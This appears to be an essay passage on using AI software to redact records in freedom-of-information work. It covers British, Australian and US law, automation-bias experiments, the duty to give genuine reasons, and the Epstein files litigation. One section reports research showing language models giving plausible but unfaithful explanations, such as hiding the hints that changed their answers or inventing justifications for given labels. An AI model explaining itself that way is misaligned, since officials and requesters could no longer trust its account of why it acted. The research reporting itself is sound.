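The SCHUFA ruling does not bind British courts, as it came after the UK left the EU, and Parliament has since rewritten the rule. Under section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, fully in force since 5 February 2026, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. If such a decision is significant and uses personal data, the organisation must tell the person about it and let them comment, contest it and have a human intervene. Stricter limits apply to sensitive data, such as health records.

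The Act has a looser test for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives nobody "an opportunity" to accept, reject or influence them. An FOI officer who could have rejected a redaction but never looked at it would have had that opportunity. Parliament chose different words for everyone else, which suggests that an unused opportunity is not enough in their case.

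The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates both data protection and FOI, published *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) as draft guidance in March 2026. In November, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described its guidance on the subject as forthcoming. Under the draft, human involvement must be active, and designing the system does not count, according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance* (2026). Under data protection law, the FOI manager who wrote the rule about home phone numbers would therefore not be involved in each redaction.

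The reviewer must also be able to influence the decision before it takes effect and have authority to change it, as Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* explains. LOTI and Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026), written for London's public bodies, adds that the review should be competent. But the ICO found that many employers using recruitment software were probably making solely automated decisions, and its *ADM impact assessment* (2026) refers to evidence of inconsistent practice.

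### When data protection rules reach an FOI decision

These rules will not apply to most refusals. They cover only significant, solely automated decisions about a person, according to the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM*. When the transport department withholds the engineer's recommendation, it makes a decision about an email. The resident could argue that the refusal has a legal effect on her because it determines her right of access. That argument would probably fail because the department has not assessed anything about her.

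The rules are more likely to protect people named in the records. Suppose the software cleared a passage about the engineer's disciplinary record for release without anyone reading it. Publication could seriously affect her, and she could reasonably say that the department had made an automated decision about her.

Requesters might also have a claim if software rated their past behaviour to identify vexatious requests, since that would be a form of profiling. People who ask for their own files might have one too, although in Britain data protection law governs those requests instead of the FOI Act. For ordinary requests like the one about the bridge, whether the human check is adequate depends mainly on administrative law.

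### Dictation and fettering

Administrative law has long dealt with officials who sign decisions they have not really made. An official must not act under *dictation*, which means letting someone else exercise a power that the law gave the official. An official also must not *fetter* a discretion by refusing to consider exceptions to a policy, a limit the House of Lords set in the British Oxygen case.

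An English case from 1970 illustrates both rules. H. Lavender and Son wanted to dig gravel from farmland. The housing minister, who decided planning appeals, had a policy of refusing permission for such land if the agriculture minister objected. The agriculture minister did object, so the housing minister refused. The High Court set the refusal aside because the objection had in effect decided the appeal. The housing minister could have given the objection great weight, but he had to decide the appeal himself.

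An FOI officer who withholds whatever the software flags is in much the same position. In Australia, the rule against dictation may not cover this officer, because the Administrative Decisions (Judicial Review) Act 1977 describes dictation as acting at the behest of "another person", and a program is not a person. The Act's rule against fettering avoids this difficulty because it forbids officials to exercise a discretion under a rule or policy without regard to the merits of the case. Accepting every flag is such a policy, even if nobody has written it down.

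Neither rule prevents an officer from taking advice. Ministers lawfully sign letters that their staff have drafted, and an officer who considers a suggested redaction and agrees with it has made a decision. The rules matter most where the officer has discretion, such as when weighing the public interest.

Proving that an approval was careless is the harder problem, because the signature looks the same either way. Since 1941, US courts have generally refused to question officials about how they reached a decision unless there is strong evidence of bad faith. In the humanities grants case, emails and testimony showed that the acting chair had left the decision to others, but few people who request records will have evidence like that.

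### What reviewers do with suggestions

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking. The experiment closest to FOI work is in *How the Accuracy and Confidence of Sensitivity Classification Affects Digital Sensitivity Review*, a 2020 University of Glasgow paper by McDonald, Macdonald and Ounis. Eight people reviewed real British government documents for personal information and material that could damage international relations.

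Each participant reviewed three batches of 20 documents, five of them sensitive. One batch came without predictions. In another, a simulated classifier was right about 15 of the 20 documents, missing two sensitive ones and wrongly flagging three others. In the third, it was always right. The participants did not know how accurate the predictions were. These are the average results:

| | No predictions | Imperfect predictions | Perfect predictions |
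|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive documents found, out of 5 | 1.6 | 2.9 | 4.3 |
| Other documents cleared, out of 15 | 10.3 | 12.0 | 11.6 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| Words reviewed per minute | 151 | 260 | 244 |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the shares of sensitive and non-sensitive documents that a reviewer judges correctly, so random guessing would score about 0.50. Without the software's predictions, the participants did no better. Even imperfect predictions made them much more accurate and 72% faster, which is a strong argument for using the software.

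Less encouragingly, the imperfect classifier would have scored 0.70 without any reviewers, so on average the people did not improve on it. They may have copied its answers, but the averages would be almost the same if they had followed 12 of its 15 correct predictions and two of its five wrong ones. McDonald and colleagues do not report how often participants followed wrong predictions, so the experiment does not measure automation bias directly. The participants did not copy everything, because none of them agreed with every prediction in the perfect batch.

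The reviewers read about 95 more words per minute when they agreed with a prediction than when they disagreed. An officer with a backlog therefore has a reason to agree.

The participants knew about FOI law but were not professional reviewers, who might have caught more mistakes. But the experiment encouraged care, because participants had training and regular breaks and had to highlight sensitive text and explain each judgement. A single expert decided the "correct" answers for each document, and in earlier work such experts had agreed with one another only moderately.

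Stites, Howell and Baxley (2023), in *Assessing the Impact of Automated Document Classification Decisions on Human Decision-Making*, asked 14 trained reviewers at Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, to decide whether paragraph-length excerpts contained classified information. Correct suggestions improved their accuracy. But when a machine-learning model wrongly labelled a classified excerpt "unclassified" and showed the terms behind its score, accuracy was 25% lower than with no suggestion.

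There was no significant fall when a different, rule-based model made the same mistake without an explanation. The explanations may have made the wrong answers more convincing, although the models also differed in other ways.

In a second experiment, seven reviewers read full documents of up to 113 pages and could consult an interactive classification guide. Correct suggestions doubled their accuracy on classified documents and cut their review time by 42%. Wrong suggestions had no clear effect, but the group was too small to rule one out. Reviewers who accepted a wrong "unclassified" label were more confident than those who correctly rejected one, so an officer's confidence is poor evidence of a careful check.

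Neither team tested a language model. HHS's redaction tool gives reasons for its suggestions, and a language model can make such reasons read smoothly whether or not they are right. The Sandia result suggests that smoothly written reasons could make wrong redactions harder to reject. Reasons could also help an officer catch a mistake, for example if one gives the wrong date for a decision.

### Five thousand redactions and one reviewer

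Suppose the transport department's software suggests 5,000 redactions for a large request, and one officer has six hours a day to check them:

| Time for each redaction | Total time | Working days |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 13.9 hours | 2.3 |
| 2 minutes | 166.7 hours | 27.8 |

If the officer did nothing else for the usual limit of 20 working days, she would have 120 hours, or about 86 seconds for each redaction. But US agencies closed about 339 requests per full-time post last year. If staff work 1,600 hours a year, that is less than five hours for an average request.

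At the fastest average speed in the Glasgow experiment, an officer could read about 43 words in ten seconds. That is enough time to confirm that a redaction covers a phone number, but not to open the decision file and check whether the head of roads had already decided when the engineer wrote her email.

Accepting a suggestion is also usually quicker than rejecting it. In Larooij and Graus's best result from a small model, about 46% of the flags were wrong, which would be 2,300 of the 5,000. If the officer took ten seconds to accept a correct redaction and two minutes to reject a wrong one, she would need about 84 hours, compared with 14 hours to accept everything. Better software would narrow the gap by making wrong redactions rarer, but people tend to miss things they seldom see.

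The department can save time by setting the length of each check according to the exemption. Suppose 4,000 of the redactions cover names and phone numbers, and the other 1,000 cover advice. If the officer spent ten seconds on each redaction in the first group and two minutes on each in the second, she would finish in about 44 hours, well within the time limit. Two minutes is too short to research the history of a decision, but she would need to do that research only once for all the emails about the same decision.

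### Designing a better check

The department could test its reviewers as well as its software. These are some of the options:

| Design | What it could reveal | Main drawback | Testing so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| The officer judges first, then sees the suggestion | How much suggestions change her judgement | Loses most of the time saved | Neither Glasgow nor Sandia tested it |
| Deliberate errors among the suggestions | Whether she catches wrong redactions | Someone must invent the errors and remove them afterwards | Neither tested it as a safeguard |
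| A second review of unflagged text | Exempt passages that the software missed | More reading | The State Department used samples in its cable project |
| A log of rejected suggestions | How often and how quickly she disagrees | Hard to interpret alone | Glasgow logged reviewers' actions, but not to test whether logging improves reviews |

The officer could judge 200 passages chosen at random before seeing the software's suggestions, which would take less than seven hours at two minutes each. Judging all 5,000 this way would defeat the purpose of the software. Suppose her decisions match the software's suggestions on 70% of the 200, but she accepts 98% of the suggestions she sees in the rest of the request. The difference would show that the suggestions affect her judgement. An experienced colleague would then have to check whether the suggestions improve her judgement, as suggestions did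 in the Glasgow experiment.

The department could measure carelessness more directly by adding errors deliberately. If it added 50 unjustified redactions and the officer rejected only 20, she would probably be missing many of the software's real mistakes too. Airports test X-ray screeners similarly, by occasionally adding the image of a weapon to a picture of a bag. The errors have to be realistic, since anyone would notice a blacked-out page number. The department must also remove the added redactions before it releases the records, or the test would cause unlawful withholding.

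Neither method finds exempt passages that the software failed to flag. If the software correctly flagged 2,700 passages, and those were 80% of the exempt passages, it would have missed about 675. The missed passages may also follow a pattern. Chen cites research in which tools for masking personal information missed more names associated with Black, Asian and Pacific Islander people. Checking a random sample of unflagged text would help show whether a tool had this problem, if the sample included enough of these names.

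Logs are the cheapest option, but a 99% acceptance rate could mean either that the software's redactions are excellent or that the officer is not reading them. The department can tell which only by comparing the rate with an independent check of the redactions. If that check found 46% of them wrong, the log would be strong evidence that the officer had approved them as a formality.

Logs can also expose the staff who do the checking. McDonald, Macdonald and Ounis (2019), in *The FACTS of Technology-Assisted Sensitivity Review*, warn that an audit could trace biased judgements to individual reviewers, and argue that staff need some assurance that their employer will not use the data against them. That assurance should also cover speed, because if managers used the log to criticise slow reviewers, staff would have another reason to accept the software's suggestions.

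## Can a machine-drafted explanation count as the agency's reasons?

An official who has checked a redaction still has to explain it, and a language model can write a convincing explanation in seconds. The agency can send that explanation as its own if the text gives the official's real grounds for withholding the passage, but it cannot use a machine-drafted explanation to justify a redaction that no official has considered.

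Reasons let the resident see why the department withheld the bridge engineer's advice, and they let a reviewer look for mistakes. When the Australian state of Victoria created a general right to reasons in 1978, its Attorney-General wanted to stop people losing the chance to challenge a wrong decision merely because they could not find out the reasons for it. Writing reasons also forces the officer to think, because a weak ground is harder to overlook on paper. If a model writes the reasons, the resident still gets an explanation and the reviewer can still test it, but the officer may never do that thinking.

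### Reasons must be the real ones

US courts generally judge a decision on the grounds the agency gave when it made it. Lawyers call this the *Chenery* rule, after a dispute over a company reorganisation that reached the Supreme Court in 1943 and 1947. The best-known recent example is the Supreme Court's *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020), which concerned DACA, a programme that shielded from deportation about 700,000 people who had come to the country as children.

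In September 2017 Elaine Duke, the acting head of Homeland Security, ended DACA for one reason, that it was unlawful. Nine months later, after three courts had found flaws in her explanation, her successor defended the decision in a new memo. It repeated Duke's reason and added that the programme was at least legally doubtful and that there were policy grounds for ending it. The Supreme Court refused to consider the additions. The department could have expanded on Duke's reason or made a new decision with new reasons, but it could not attach new reasons to the old decision.

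Justice Kavanaugh thought the rule should stop only lawyers, not agency heads, from supplying reasons late. The majority replied that "the problem is the timing, not the speaker". By that logic, the rule also bars a late justification from a language model.

The High Court of Australia took a similar view in *Wingfoot v Kocak* (2013), where a medical panel had to give written reasons for its opinion on a worker's neck injury. The court held that the reasons must explain "the actual path of reasoning" that led to the opinion, in enough detail for a court to see whether the panel had made a legal error. The panel did not have to explain why it disagreed with other doctors, so its reasons could be short as long as they were true. The court added that a judge might sometimes infer from the evidence that written reasons had left out a step.

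Mondaq's *Review panel wrong footed by Wingfoot* describes a later case in which a court ruled against a panel that had not set out its actual path of reasoning. The panel had found a cartilage tear that neither side had mentioned.

The *Wingfoot* test came from the statute on medical panels, and Australian common law imposes no general duty to give reasons for decisions made under statutes. But the Australian Government Solicitor's *Express law No. 200* (2013) advised federal agencies that many of the court's comments apply to them when a law requires written reasons, as section 26 of the FOI Act does.

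The main English case is *Regina v Westminster City Council Ex Parte Ermakov* (1995). A man who had moved from Greece asked the council for emergency housing. The council wrote to Greece to check his story, got no reply, and refused him. When he challenged the refusal, the housing officer swore that the real reason was a different one, that the man had accommodation available in Greece. The Court of Appeal did not let the council change its reasons.

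English courts may admit later evidence that clarifies the original reasons and, in exceptional cases, evidence that corrects or adds to them. A more recent ruling, reported by Estates Gazette, states the test as "elucidation not fundamental alteration, confirmation not contradiction". UK Human Rights Blog's *When a decision-maker gives retro-reasons* (2013) describes a planning case in which a council approved 25 houses although its policy allowed about 12. The council's formal reasons were wrong on this point, and it offered evidence that the committee had known the true position. The Court of Appeal held that the judge should not have relied on that evidence because it contradicted the official record.

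### Where information requests differ

US courts relax the *Chenery* rule in FOIA cases because they decide the matter afresh. According to the Department of Justice, an agency does not lose an exemption by leaving it out of its decision letter. It must normally raise the exemption before the trial judge rules, although courts have allowed later claims when the facts or the law changed or the agency made a pure mistake. The department holding the engineer's advice could therefore cite the wrong exemption and correct this after the resident sued.

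The rule is much stricter when a company sues to *prevent* a release. Suppose the software labelled Harlow Steel's price "not exempt", the department decided to publish it on that basis, and Harlow Steel sued. The judge would look only at the administrative record. In a 1987 case of this kind, the D.C. Circuit held that an agency could not give its reasons for the first time in court. Poorly recorded reasons could therefore matter more when the department releases information than when it withholds it.

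### Three ways to draft the letter

Suppose the officer has opened the decision file, decided to withhold the engineer's recommendation and made notes on why. If a model then turns her notes into a clear paragraph, the reasons are still hers, just as they would be if a colleague had drafted the letter.

The model may change the meaning of the officer's notes. If her notes say that release "could" make engineers less frank and the model writes "would", it has added a finding she did not make. The choice between those words can decide whether an agency has shown harm, as the FBI discovered when it tried to withhold the draft Inspector General's report. The officer needs to compare the letter with her notes before she signs it.

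Alternatively, the software might propose a redaction and a reason together, as HHS's tool does. If the officer reads the email, checks that the decision was still open and agrees with the proposed reason, she has adopted it as her own. But if she clicks "accept" after ten seconds, her actual reason is that the software flagged the sentence and she trusted it. If the agency gave that reason in its letter, it would be honest but would not show that the exemption applied. If it instead gave the model's account of the timing and the harm, it would be describing reasoning that no official had done.

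Finally, suppose someone has already blacked out the sentence without recording why, and the officer asks a model to justify the redaction. If an official withheld the sentence for some other reason, sending the model's version would repeat the mistake in *Ermakov*. If software made the redaction alone, there would be no original reasons to clarify. In Landmark Chambers' *Ioannou v Secretary of State for Communities and Local Government* (2014), an English court warned that late witness statements risk "fitting answers to omissions", which language models are very good at doing.

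However, the law requires the agency to have its reasons by the time it decides, which can be after someone blacks out the text. If the officer checks the model's justification against the file before she sends the letter, and is willing to restore the sentence if the justification fails, she is making the decision then, and her reasons are on time. If she has already sent the letter, a US agency can still make a new decision, as the Supreme Court explained in *Regents*.

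### Do models report what produced their answers?

A proposed reason may not show how the software reached its label, though an officer who accepts it quickly might assume that it does. Researchers call an explanation *faithful* if it reflects what produced an answer and *plausible* if it looks reasonable to a reader. An explanation can be plausible without being faithful. *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (2026) warns that this is especially worrying in law, because principled-sounding text can conceal a biased or arbitrary result.

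One way to test faithfulness is to ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint pointing to a particular answer, such as a remark that the user favours it. If the model switches to that answer, researchers check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, did this with 12 openly available models and 498 questions, in 41,832 runs. The hints changed the answer 10,276 times.

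Individual models acknowledged the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of these cases. For hints about what the user thought, the overall rate was 53.9%. Researchers at Anthropic had used the same method in 2025 and found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. In their tests, the explanations that left out the hint were longer than those that mentioned it, so a detailed explanation is not necessarily faithful.

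Young also searched for keywords in the working that models produce before they answer and in the answers themselves. Models acknowledged the hint in about 87.5% of the workings but only 28.6% of the answers. An agency that saved only the final answer could therefore lose most of the evidence about what influenced that answer. The exact percentages are uncertain, because different ways of counting acknowledgements changed the overall result by up to 13 percentage points. Exam questions with planted hints also differ from ordinary FOI work, though an officer who writes "we would rather not release this" in a prompt gives the model a similar hint.

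Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, reached a more favourable result. They asked 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, yes-or-no questions such as whether a patient had heart disease, and asked for an explanation. Other models then predicted what the first model would say about a slightly different patient, with and without seeing its explanation. The test used 7,000 such pairs. If A is the accuracy of the predictions without the explanation and B is their accuracy with it, the score is:

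(B − A) ÷ (1 − A)

For example, an explanation that raised accuracy from 70% to 76% would remove a fifth of the errors and score 20%. The 18 models scored between 11% and 37%. A model's own explanations also helped more than those another model wrote for the same answers, even when the other model was stronger. This suggests that models have some information about their own decisions that an outsider lacks, and it counts against using a second model to justify redactions that the first one made.

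But between 5% and 15% of explanations were so misleading that all five predicting models got the next answer wrong. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men instead of swerving into four women, and wrote that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved. Larger commercial models did not clearly give more faithful explanations than smaller ones, so an agency should not assume that a more capable model will explain its decisions more faithfully.

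The department could run a similar test on its own software. Suppose the model labels the engineer's recommendation exempt, with the explanation that the head of roads had not yet decided. The department could change the date of the decision in the file to 1 March, three days before the email, and run the model again. If the label stayed the same, the stated reason probably did not produce it.

The way an agency asks for an explanation also matters. According to *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), a model's written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to reach the answer, as it might when comparing dates in several documents. On other tasks, the model may keep producing reasoning long after it has settled on an answer. An explanation is less likely to be faithful if the agency supplies the answer first. *Opening the Black Box* (2026) describes experiments in which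 models given an answer as a hint often invented a derivation to support it. ChatGPT's defence of wrong exemption labels in the White House papers test fits this pattern. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) notes that asking for an explanation can itself change the model's answers, so an agency that adds such a request should measure accuracy again.

A March 2026 proposal from Sunshine Week, an annual campaign for open government, would have AI systems create the Vaughn index and keep accurate explanations of how they made each determination. A model can draft an index, but given these findings, its own account of how it chose a label is weak evidence. A log of the instructions, the documents supplied and the model version would be more reliable, although it would not show why the model chose the label.

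### Officials use stock phrases too

Defenders of machine-drafted reasons can fairly reply that human-written ones are often poor. Kevin Bell, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *FOIA Deserves Sincerity, Not More Bullshit* (2026), argues that insincerity already pervades the system, and notes that Congress strengthened FOIA in 1974 partly so that people could learn the real reasons for government action. Baron, in *Further Thoughts on FOIA's Future*, reports that even ChatGPT-3.5's explanations for withholding deliberative passages were at least as good as those in typical agency letters. They often described who was advising whom and what kind of proposal the document contained. He thought they still fell well short of what lawyers write in administrative appeals.

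Even careful professionals can give reasons that leave out what influenced them. In a 2016 experiment by Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn, 31 US federal judges decided a simulated war crimes appeal. The researchers varied the precedent and a legally irrelevant factor, how sympathetic the defendant seemed. The judges tended to favour the sympathetic defendant but did not mention sympathy in their reasons. Posner and Saran (2026) repeated the experiment with GPT-4o in *Judge AI*, and the model followed the precedent regardless of how sympathetic the defendant seemed.

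Another argument is that an exemption either applies or doesn't, whatever led the agency to claim it. This is convincing when the agency withholds the engineer's home phone number.

The argument for counting a machine-drafted explanation as the agency's reasons is less convincing when the law makes someone's judgement part of the test. Section 36 of the British Act requires a minister's opinion, and a model cannot explain an opinion that the minister never formed. The US harm standard depends on what the agency "reasonably foresees", which also seems to require that somebody foresaw the harm. In practice, US courts are more forgiving, since they let the FBI justify withholding the draft report with fuller declarations at its second attempt.

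The argument also offers little to people who never go to court. The decision letter may be the only explanation they receive, and they will use it to decide whether to appeal. Bad letters written by people are a good reason to improve the letters, perhaps with a model's help, but they don't make it acceptable to send the resident reasons that nobody held.

### One recommendation in a draft memo

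Suppose one of the 140 emails has a draft memo attached, dated 11 March, from a budget analyst to the head of roads. It includes the sentence: "We should pay for the new bearings by putting off the resurfacing of Mill Lane until next year." A poor justification for withholding it would be:

> This sentence is predecisional and deliberative. Releasing it would chill frank discussion within the department and confuse the public.

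Nothing here is specific to the memo, and a model could write it without reading the sentence. In the following version, the facts in bold are not in the memo, so a model could not know them unless someone supplied them:

> We have withheld one sentence of a draft memo of 11 March from a budget analyst to the head of roads, under Exemption 5. It recommends delaying another project to pay for the bearings. **The head of roads did not decide how to pay for them until 2 April, and then used the emergency reserve.** **We found no later document that adopts the recommendation.** **Analysts propose projects to delay every spring. After a newspaper published their 2024 proposals, they made the 2025 ones only by telephone, and the head of roads chose between them without written costs.** We expect release of this sentence to have the same effect. **We have released the rest of the memo.**

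The decision file would supply the date and outcome, but somebody has to search later documents for signs that the department adopted the recommendation. The story about the telephone calls may exist only in the memories of budget office staff. A model can propose the resulting prediction, but an official has to consider the evidence and agree.

With all this material, a model could probably draft the better version faster, and perhaps more clearly, than the officer could. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) recommends basing machine-written explanations on record material that people can verify. The department could require the software to link each factual claim to a document or a named official's note, and to leave a gap where it has neither, so that the officer can see what she still has to find out.

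### Invented facts and cases

A model without the decision file might instead write that the head of roads decided on 28 March. The sentence would read just as well as the true one. False statements like this are called hallucinations.

Invented court cases have attracted the most attention. In 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited decisions ChatGPT had made up. Posner and Saran cite tests published in 2024 in which models hallucinated in 58% to 88% of legal tasks. Those figures are out of date, as models have improved greatly and many can now look up the cases they cite. Baron and his colleagues found no invented cases even in ChatGPT-3.5's explanations, but Baron still wants legal staff to check every citation. Real cases can also mislead if they are out of date, as are many pre-2019 rulings on business information.

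An invented fact in an FOI letter is more dangerous than an invented court case. The resident can look up a case in a few minutes, but she can't check the date because she has no access to the decision file. A lawsuit might not expose the error either. US courts presume that agencies make their declarations in good faith, and the Department of Justice notes that a requester cannot overcome this presumption with speculation. The official who signs the declaration under penalty of perjury may be the only person able to compare the model's date with the file.

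## Can appeals and courts correct machine-assisted withholding?

A reviewer who decides a request afresh can correct a bad redaction whether a person or a program made it. But US requesters appeal fewer than one in 20 decisions that withhold information, and a judge who hears a case usually relies on the agency's own account of its work. Reviewers also can't undo a disclosure, such as an agency's publication of someone's home phone number.

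### Why the software might not matter

If the resident challenges the decision to withhold the bridge engineer's recommendation, a US judge would ask whether the deliberative process privilege covers the sentence and whether releasing it would cause harm. The transport department must release the sentence unless it proves both, regardless of who or what first suggested the redaction.

Reviewers in Australia and Britain have similar powers. The Australian Information Commissioner can replace an agency's decision, and the agency has to justify its refusal. In Britain, a requester can complain to the Information Commissioner and then appeal to the First-tier Tribunal, which can reconsider the commissioner's findings of fact. These reviewers don't normally ask whether an officer was tired when she redacted a document, so asking how her software worked may seem odd. A hearing about prompts and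 cut-off scores could take days without helping the judge decide whether the head of roads had made his decision by 4 March.

This argument is convincing when the reviewer can read the sentence and establish its history. It is weaker where the law makes an official's opinion part of the test. Under section 36 of the British Act, the tribunal asks whether the minister's opinion was reasonable. It cannot supply an opinion of its own, so it has to find out whether the minister formed one.

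How the agency reached its decision matters much more in judicial review. A court that asks whether the agency considered the right things needs to know if a search tool excluded emails that nobody read. But requesters in Australia and Britain usually reach a court only after a tribunal has decided the case afresh. The court then looks for legal errors in the tribunal's decision, and the agency's use of software may no longer be at issue.

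### How few refusals reach a reviewer

US agencies withheld information in response to about 669,000 requests in the 2025 fiscal year and received 32,059 appeals, equal to about 4.8% of that number. Some appeals concern delays, fees or searches that found nothing, so requesters probably challenged an even smaller share of those withholding decisions.

Suppose a department's software wrongly blacks out the same kind of sentence in 1,000 responses, each to a different person. If 48 of those people (4.8%) appealed and all of them won, the other 952 would still not get their sentence. People with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, but requesters cannot see what the department has blacked out, so they have little idea how strong their cases are.

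A program may repeat the same mistake more consistently than different officers would, so one successful appeal could reveal a fault that affects hundreds of requests. The agency could then correct the program's instructions and check earlier responses. However, a reviewer's decision usually covers only the records in dispute, and the agency may not look any further. Australia's welfare department, for example, kept averaging incomes after losing about 29 times at the tribunal.

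The first US appeal also goes to the agency that made the decision. If the appeals officer runs the same software on the same email, it will probably suggest the same redaction, and she may take the match as confirmation. Suing costs more and takes longer than appealing. At the State Department, lawsuits involve only about 1% of requests.

### What the judge gets to see

US courts decide most FOIA cases without a trial, based on written declarations that they presume the agency made in good faith. The D.C. Circuit also presumes that the agency has released everything it could reasonably separate from the exempt material, unless the requester produces some evidence to the contrary.

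These presumptions are reasonable when an officer has read the records line by line. But an officer who approved 5,000 suggested redactions after spending ten seconds on each could truthfully swear that she had reviewed every one. Unless something looked wrong, the judge would have no reason to ask how long she had spent on them.

In most civil lawsuits, the person suing could demand the software's records and question the officer under oath. Courts rarely allow this process, called *discovery*, in FOIA cases. When they do, they usually limit it to how the agency searched for and classified its records, or to signs of bad faith. Questions about redaction software might well fit within those limits. But the requester would generally need some evidence of a problem first, and the best evidence is likely to be in the software's logs.

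A judge can instead read the withheld passages in private. That works well for one email, but few judges have time to read 5,000 redacted passages and research the history of each decision behind them.

### The Epstein files

In November 2025 Congress passed a law ordering the Justice Department to publish its files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. The resulting lawsuit is about that law, not FOIA, but it has tested how well a court can correct mistakes in a very large release.

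The House passed the Epstein Files Transparency Act by 427 votes to 1. It gave the attorney general 30 days to publish all the department's unclassified records about Epstein, his accomplice Ghislaine Maxwell and their associates. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Phang v. Blanche* (2026) sets out the five kinds of material that the department could withhold:

- information identifying victims, and personal or medical files whose release would clearly invade someone's privacy without justification
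- child sexual abuse material
- material that would jeopardise an active investigation or prosecution, as long as the withholding was narrow and temporary
- images of death, physical abuse or injury
- properly classified national security or foreign policy information.

The Act prohibited withholding on grounds of embarrassment, harm to reputation or political sensitivity. For every redaction, the department had to publish a written justification in the *Federal Register*, the government's official journal, and send it to Congress.

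The Department of Justice's *Epstein Files Transparency Act* (2026), a letter to Congress dated 30 January, says that the department collected more than six million pages that might fall under the Act. More than 500 lawyers and other staff reviewed them, and a second team of 40 lawyers checked samples. By 30 January, six weeks after the deadline, the department had published nearly 3.5 million pages. It had redacted or withheld about 200,000 pages under legal privileges, including the deliberative process privilege. None of these privileges is among the Act's five grounds for withholding.

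The department had promised a log of the privileged material but did not provide one with the releases. Its February report to Congress summarised the redactions and their legal basis in four paragraphs.

The department had also published things it should have kept back. On 2 February it acknowledged that several thousand documents and media files might have included information identifying victims, and said it had taken them down. The victims' lawyers called the harm "irreversible". Katie Phang, a lawyer and journalist who has reported on Epstein for years, sued in April. Her *Complaint* alleges that the releases revealed at least 43 victims' names, some of them more than 100 times, and that more than two dozen of these victims had been abused as minors. A court can order the department to remove a page from its website, but the order would not remove copies that people have already downloaded.

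### Why Phang could sue

The Act does not say that members of the public can enforce it. Phang therefore relied on the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets people challenge an agency's final action if they have no other adequate remedy in court. The department argued that she had an adequate remedy because she could make a FOIA request.

Judge Emmet Sullivan of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia disagreed, explaining that FOIA's broader exemptions would probably cover the names and internal documents Phang wanted. An agency could refuse to review foreign-language files as too burdensome, and FOIA would not require it to create a redaction log that did not exist. The department also said in replies to two FOIA requests that the Epstein law had required a "much broader and less redacted release" than FOIA would have.

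The department pointed to a table it had published, the *EFTA-FOIA Crosswalk*, which matches the Act's grounds for withholding to FOIA exemptions. Sullivan thought the table showed only that five very specific grounds corresponded to broader exemptions.

His reasoning would not help the resident who wants the bridge emails. FOIA gives her a suitable way to challenge the redactions, so she could not sue under the Administrative Procedure Act instead just to see the department's administrative record. The people with the strongest claim to see how an agency used its software may therefore be those who sue under another disclosure law or who sue to prevent a release.

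On 25 June 2026 Sullivan granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues. The department had to:

- remove the redactions of certain names in eight emails and two internal documents, or explain why it should not
- release FBI agents' notes of interviews with a woman who had accused Epstein and President Trump of abusing her as a child, or explain why it should not (Trump has denied wrongdoing)
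- begin reviewing foreign-language records
- publish the redaction log.

Sullivan rejected the department's arguments that the court could not hear the case and that no injunction was needed. The department had not answered Phang's claims that it had broken the Act, so he treated them as conceded for the purposes of the injunction. He did not examine whether each redaction was lawful, and his opinion does not mention AI.

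### What the injunction achieved

The injunction produced some corrections. In July the department gave Sullivan ten unredacted documents to read in private. It also admitted wrongly redacting one of Epstein's own email addresses, according to Ms. Magazine's *Todd Blanche Confirmed as Attorney General* (2026), but defended nearly all its other redactions. Phang chose which documents to challenge, so one admitted mistake among them is weak evidence about the error rate in the other 3.5 million pages.

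Jana (2026), in *Justice Department Appeals Order to Release Epstein FBI Interview Notes*, reports that the Justice Department published its redaction report in the *Federal Register* in August, six months after sending it to Congress. The department had resisted releasing the FBI notes, partly because they would need more redaction and because, it argued, they duplicated typed reports it had already published. Phang found nearly 100 similar handwritten notes on the department's website. On 9 October Sullivan ordered the department to prepare redacted copies, and it finished them within a week.

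Other parts of the order have moved more slowly. The department had set aside foreign-language records, saying it was "not practicable" for its first reviewers to tell whether the Act covered them. Sullivan rejected this in September but declined to hold Attorney General Todd Blanche in contempt. The Dispute Index's *Phang v. Blanche* (2026) reports that the department appealed, and that on 28 October the D.C. Circuit refused to pause the review because the department had not shown that merely starting it would cause irreparable harm.

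Publishing the FBI notes is different, because a later ruling in the department's favour could not make them secret again. Sullivan ordered their publication by 23 November. The department asked the D.C. Circuit that evening to block the order, according to Raw Story's *Blanche's 'telling' slip-up in filing leaves door open for Epstein files release* (2026). Courts have good reason to be careful about releases they cannot reverse, but the requester has to wait longer as a result. The D.C. Circuit will not hear argument on the foreign-language records until March 2027, 15 months after the Act's deadline for publishing everything.

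### Did AI make the redactions?

In November 2026 the department filed a declaration in which its chief information officer, Shantrell Nicole Collier, identified the review software as Everlaw, a platform that stores documents and lets lawyers search, label and redact them. Raw Story's *DOJ's 'egregious' Jeffrey Epstein redactions flagged by legal expert* (2026) notes that Everlaw offers generative AI tools but says it was unclear whether the department's reviewers had used them.

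Phang (2026) went further, writing that Blanche had admitted the department "used AI software to redact & withhold documents". She later said that generative AI had done the first review. The reported contents of the declaration do not establish this. Many office programs now include AI features, and buying such a program does not show that anyone used those features for a particular task.

In an earlier report, *DOJ AI Tools Lead Epstein Files Redactions*, Keough (2025) cited unnamed federal prosecutors who said the department had searched nearly all the Epstein documents with Veritone's AI software and an in-house tool. The declaration names a different product, but the accounts could both be true, since the department might have searched with one program and redacted with another. Nothing the department has published confirms Keough's report.

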